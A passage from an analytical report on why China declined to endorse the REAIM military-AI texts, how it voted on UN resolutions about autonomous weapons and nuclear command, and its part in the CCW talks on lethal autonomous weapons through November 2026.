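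The nuclear clause covered a subject the earlier text had avoided. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted it among the blueprint's three most notable points, along with legal review and data governance.

China's public statements do not identify any of these clauses as the problem. When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit the next day, the spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's principles "were well recognized by other parties" and that China would remain "open and constructive". The transcript, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), does not mention the blueprint. A more irritable article in the state-run Global Times, *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), accused Reuters and others of having "hyped"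 China's failure to endorse the blueprint, but gave no reason for it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima and agreed on the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before.

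If China objected to the nuclear clause in Seoul, it probably objected to the breadth of the wording rather than the basic principle. The clause calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", which is much broader than the Lima sentence. An army that let software search satellite data for missile launches, without a person checking the result, could comply with the Lima sentence as long as a leader made the final decision, but would have trouble complying with the Seoul clause. China may also have preferred to make the concession directly to Washington. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand. No Chinese official has confirmed either explanation in the statements on Seoul and Lima.

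The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that both leaders stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's record of the meeting omits this, although China itself had used the phrase in 2021. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons and called the principle "a good place to start". The leaders set up no way to verify that either country follows it.

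Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in September 2026 to establish a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

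The Shenzhen understanding goes further than the Lima sentence because it includes conventional war, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the Lima sentence, while the Shenzhen understanding is known from Bessent's remarks on television. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding refers to "major" actions, and a loitering munition that picks out one radar is unlikely to count as one, so the understanding may not affect most of the weapons under discussion in Geneva.

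### A Coruña, February 2026

The organizers of the third summit, in Spain, wanted governments to put the earlier principles into practice. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* invites them to conduct legal reviews, test AI systems for defined uses, keep audit trails, report incidents and investigate after operations. It also suggests that they appoint a responsible official, share their policies, arrange visits and set up crisis communications. All the measures between states are voluntary, and governments need only share what their national security allows.

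Eighty-five countries took part, and 35 of them had endorsed the text by the end of the summit. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, but China and the United States are still not among them. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said that weapons must "always remain under human control" and that countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage". He added that China would continue to "advance military intelligentization" but would not enter an arms race and would keep its policy transparent. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces his remarks.

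China declined to endorse the 2026 text even though it contains no nuclear clause and does not name the US declaration, so neither of those passages can fully explain China's refusals. They may still have played some part, because the 2026 text builds on the Seoul blueprint and commits endorsers to raising awareness of the blueprint's principles. A government that had refused the blueprint might not want to accept it indirectly.

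### Explanations for not signing

Chinese officials have said which forums and principles they prefer, but neither Mao in 2024 nor Li in 2026 gave a reason for not signing. Both spoke in favor of multilateralism, and Li asked governments to support the UN in "playing its due role". Support for multilateralism does not by itself explain why China stopped endorsing the summit texts after 2023, since Tan had said much the same at the 2023 summit, whose text China endorsed. It fits the 2026 decision better than the 2024 one, because by 2026 the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on military AI and governments could pursue the subject there.

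The other explanations come from analysts and journalists. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is wary of any agreement it has not helped to design and sees such efforts as attempts to limit its military edge. Some Chinese researchers express similar distrust. Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a commentary from a Tsinghua University research center after the first summit, argued that the United States and Europe use "soft rules" to build their own advantage. But China endorsed the text from the summit in The Hague, which the Netherlands and South Korea had also run. If distrust of the organizers is the explanation, it must have grown since then, or mattered more as the texts became more specific.

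Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*, offered several reasons after A Coruña, which Geopolitechs summarized. He thought that "responsible use" was too vague, that the text could entrench Western dominance, and that China needed room to develop military AI while it was catching up. He also argued that secrecy makes any rule hard to verify, so each side fears that the other will cheat. These reasons are hard to reconcile with his description of the declaration as incomplete and non-binding, since it is hard to see how such a text could constrain China's research. His complaint about vagueness is also awkward because China's own formula, "people-centered", is vague too.

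His argument about secrecy is stronger. A voluntary text cannot force a government to reveal anything, but an endorser that published no review procedures and reported no incidents would face questions. The 2023 text created few expectations of such disclosure and the 2026 text created many, which would explain why China endorsed the first and declined the second. It could also explain why the United States declined in 2026. It explains China's refusal in Seoul less well, because the provisions on testing and legal review there only encouraged further work, and the United States endorsed the text. The nuclear clause remains the most plausible obstacle in that case.

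## China's UN votes and its part in the Geneva talks, 2023 to 2026

### Four votes on autonomous weapons

China abstained when the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It abstained again in 2025, and reportedly in committee in October 2026. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly | China | Other permanent members |
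|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | Russia against; France, UK and US in favor |
| 79/62 (2024) | Talks in New York in 2025, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Did not vote against | Russia against; none of the others against |
| 80/57 (2025) | CCW parties should complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Russia and US against; France and UK in favor |
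| Draft of October 2026 | Fourth annual text on the subject | 163–5–9 | No confirmed vote by 5 December | Reportedly abstained | Unconfirmed |

The 2025 vote is the best documented. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the six opponents, including Russia, the United States and Israel, and the seven countries that abstained: China, Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. For 2024, the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* lists the three opponents, Belarus, North Korea and Russia, but not the abstainers. China therefore did not vote against the resolution that year, but the document does not show whether it voted in favor.

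*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports the 163 votes in favor in October 2026. The rest of that tally, including China's abstention, is less certain. The full Assembly usually votes about a month after the committee, and in 2025 it voted on 1 December.

A note in the UN library's catalog entry for General Assembly resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained. The note also cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting, although the vote took place at the 52nd.

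### What the abstentions do and do not signal

The Assembly counts only votes for and against toward a majority, so an abstention cannot stop a resolution. By abstaining, China avoided siding with Russia, which voted against all three adopted resolutions, and with the United States, which voted against the one in 2025. It also avoided endorsing texts that pointed toward negotiations.

A government's abstention is weak evidence of whether it wants a treaty. China and Turkey abstained on the same text in 2025. China said at the time that it supported a binding instrument in principle, but Turkey told the GGE the next year that the group's work should not become a step toward one.

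A government's stated reasons are therefore more informative than its vote, but China's are hard to find. The United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025) records the explanations delegations gave on 4 November, when the committee expected to vote on the resolution. China was not among the delegations that explained their position on it before the voting began. The committee then postponed the vote on the resolution and adopted it two days later, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

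Explaining its position at the same meeting, Russia objected that the sponsors were pushing governments toward treaty negotiations nobody had agreed to. It also repeated its arguments from earlier talks that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could be more precise. Iran said it would abstain because the text did not clearly define the weapons and because the GGE was the right place to discuss them. The United Kingdom, speaking for 15 countries, supported the call for the GGE to finish its work but insisted that any negotiations stay within the CCW. Poland and Turkey joined that statement but abstained in the full Assembly.

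Iran's reasons are close to the conditions China had set out a few days earlier. China may well have had the same reasons, but no Chinese explanation of the 2025 vote has been found.

### Votes on military AI and nuclear command

China has been more willing to support resolutions on military AI in general. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China almost certainly voted in favor, because it took part in other votes that day and is not among the ten governments the United Nations lists as opposing or abstaining. Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva, and China's disarmament ambassador spoke at them in June 2026. China's vote on the earlier resolution, 79/239 of December 2024, is unconfirmed.

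In December 2025, the General Assembly also adopted Resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems. It demands continued "human control and oversight" of command, control and communications. Xi and Biden had applied this principle in 2024 only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a much narrower scope. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, leaving China as the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not.

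China's vote on resolution 80/23 has some bearing on its refusal to endorse the REAIM blueprint in Seoul. If China declined because the blueprint's nuclear clause was too broad, either a vote against the resolution or an abstention would be consistent with that. The UN's summary does not name the 44 governments that abstained.

### China's conditions for a treaty

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), delivered about a week before the 2025 committee vote, called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China said governments should first seek consensus on "working characterisations" of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. A month later, it submitted a paper for the annual CCW meeting that did not mention a binding instrument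 on autonomous weapons. In that paper, China supported further GGE discussions under the existing mandate and hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible".

These terms could postpone a treaty indefinitely. China named no date and no criteria for maturity, so it can always say that the time has not come. Requiring consensus on definitions first also lets any CCW party block negotiations before they start. One of those parties is Russia, which denies that new law is needed.

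The usual reply is that rules without the major military powers would achieve little. Russia made a version of this argument in its 2025 explanation of vote, saying that all the key states take part in the GGE. In its statement, Britain likewise called the group the best chance of rules that all states would accept. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations, and none of them has nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could end up in a similar position if China, Russia and the United States all stayed out.

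But this is an argument for keeping the major powers involved, and they can take part in negotiations as well as preliminary discussions. Powers also change their minds shortly before or during talks. The United States opposed a protocol on blinding lasers until three weeks before the conference that negotiated it. If states had waited for agreement before negotiating, there would have been no protocol in 1995.

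China's conditions are easier to defend where they are specific. Negotiators need to know which weapons they are discussing, and the GGE was already working on a description. Its progress in 2026 made it possible to see whether China would still want to wait once governments had a working one.

### The GGE's text of September 2026

The GGE's 2023 mandate was to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let governments draft the substance of possible rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised his draft after each round of talks.

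Many of the changes were to single words. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair's team replaced "user" with "operator" and restored "identify" alongside "select and engage". By December 2025, under the draft from the GGE on LAWS, a weapon could also still qualify as a lethal autonomous weapon if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets or if it was used only to damage objects.

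On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of talks left, the chair presented a revised report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that he had removed a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Some governments would not accept the word "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The change brought the text closer to China's preference for regulating use but not production, though the chair did not say which governments had objected.

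Most of the first reactions were favorable. Switzerland called the text the minimum it could accept and wanted to be sure it kept the two-tier approach of prohibiting some systems and regulating others. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept it without changes. France reminded the others that they were not writing a treaty. China was not among the first eleven delegations to respond. The chair then moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening.

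The next day he put on record how the group understood its description of the weapons. In the United Nations transcript of that session, only Turkey asked to speak afterward. It said the report created no new legal obligations and the description was "without prejudice to future understandings". The group adopted the report by consensus that night, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's later remarks to the committee preparing the Review Conference. China therefore did not block the report. But China did not speak in either of the September exchanges, so they do not show what it had asked for or what it gave up.

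### How the description differs from China's five features

The chair called the description a "working characterization", almost exactly the term China had used the year before. He explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on the purpose it was designed for or its main function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria but did not adopt them.

The GGE's description and China's definition differ most clearly on the loitering munition that searches for air-defense radars and that its crew can recall. It lacks three of the five features in China's definition, but it would count as a lethal autonomous weapon system under the GGE's description because it can find, choose and strike a radar without anyone intervening.

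The crew set the munition to look for radars, but the chair said a system still fits the description if people set only a category of targets and the system selects which objects within it to attack. The recall link does not exclude the munition either, because the description depends on what the munition can do without a person, not on whether a person could step in. At least under the wording of the December draft, it also makes no difference that the target is equipment.

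The munition might not qualify if it could attack only a particular radar battery that officers had identified before launch. The chair distinguished such a "specific group of targets", chosen by the people planning the attack, from a general category. A munition that could also search freely would presumably still qualify, even if its crew restricted it to such a target.

| Feature in China's definition | Needed under the GGE's description? |
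|---|---|
| Lethality | A weapon is needed, but its use need not cause loss of life |
| No human involvement during the whole task | No, only the ability to identify, select and engage without an operator |
| Impossibility of termination | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | No |
| Evolution through learning | No |

China joined consensus on a much broader description of autonomous weapons than its own, but it did not accept a broader ban. The description sets out which weapons are under discussion, and governments could still prohibit a few and regulate the others. Under its own 2022 scheme, China could class the loitering munition as acceptable and still insist that a ban apply only to weapons with all five features. The dispute over China's definition has therefore moved from what an autonomous weapon is to which autonomous weapons to prohibit.

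### Rival proposals for the Review Conference

The GGE's mandate ended with its report, and the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what came next. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol over 25 days of meetings in 2027. A draft would go to the CCW parties at the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal did not say what the protocol should prohibit, but the negotiators would start from the GGE's text. The negotiations would also stay inside the CCW, as China wanted.

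On 22 October a group of 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The group included France and Germany, but the United Kingdom did not back its statement. The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

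The United States largely favored letting each government impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. At the conference it proposed taking five years to settle a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which also draws on the Guardian. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed this proposal and said governments could negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

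### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday, 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining over the text. Schialer's timetable had clear majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some governments wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and the reference to a protocol with "instrument or instruments".

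On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Over the following hours this became a protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text called on governments to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and the parties eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

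Løvold blamed both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. According to the Guardian's account, as summarized in Bot Mutiny, however, diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans had been looking for a statement everyone could accept.

### What is known of China's position in November

Løvold's account of the bargaining does not mention China. The only available evidence of China's position is one sentence in Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian. That sentence lists China and Iran, along with European and NATO states, among those that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". No Chinese statement from the conference has come to light, so it is not known whether China backed the one-year proposal, Schialer's timetable or only the idea of a protocol.

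The sentence is weak evidence. The same summary lists France and Germany among governments that resisted being bound by a new law, although both had joined the October call for a negotiating mandate and both belong to the European and NATO group that the summary describes as supportive or willing. "Willingness" may mean only that a government would not have stood in the way.

Even so, the report is evidence against the charge that China set its conditions merely to delay. Two months after the GGE agreed on a working description, China was apparently prepared to let a protocol go ahead, or at least did not lead the opposition to one. The report is weaker evidence that China was committed to strict rules. Russia was expected to resist any binding mandate, so China could say it was willing to negotiate without much risk of having to do so, and the proposals would not have prevented China from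 defending the five features once talks began.

### The work due by 2028

Governments have about two years for the new task, with a target of 2028, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story. The parties left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, as Channel NewsAsia also reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They could still make it a protocol at a later meeting, but that would again require consensus.

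In 2027 and 2028 China will have to take positions it has so far avoided. If governments write prohibitions into the text, they must decide whether a weapon with two or three of the five features is acceptable, and whether a ban should cover production and transfer. China can also say whether it regards conditions as mature now that the group has agreed on a working description. Løvold expects governments that want a treaty to pursue one outside the CCW. If they do, China would have to choose between joining negotiations in a forum it considers less appropriate and staying with a process whose result Russia can block.
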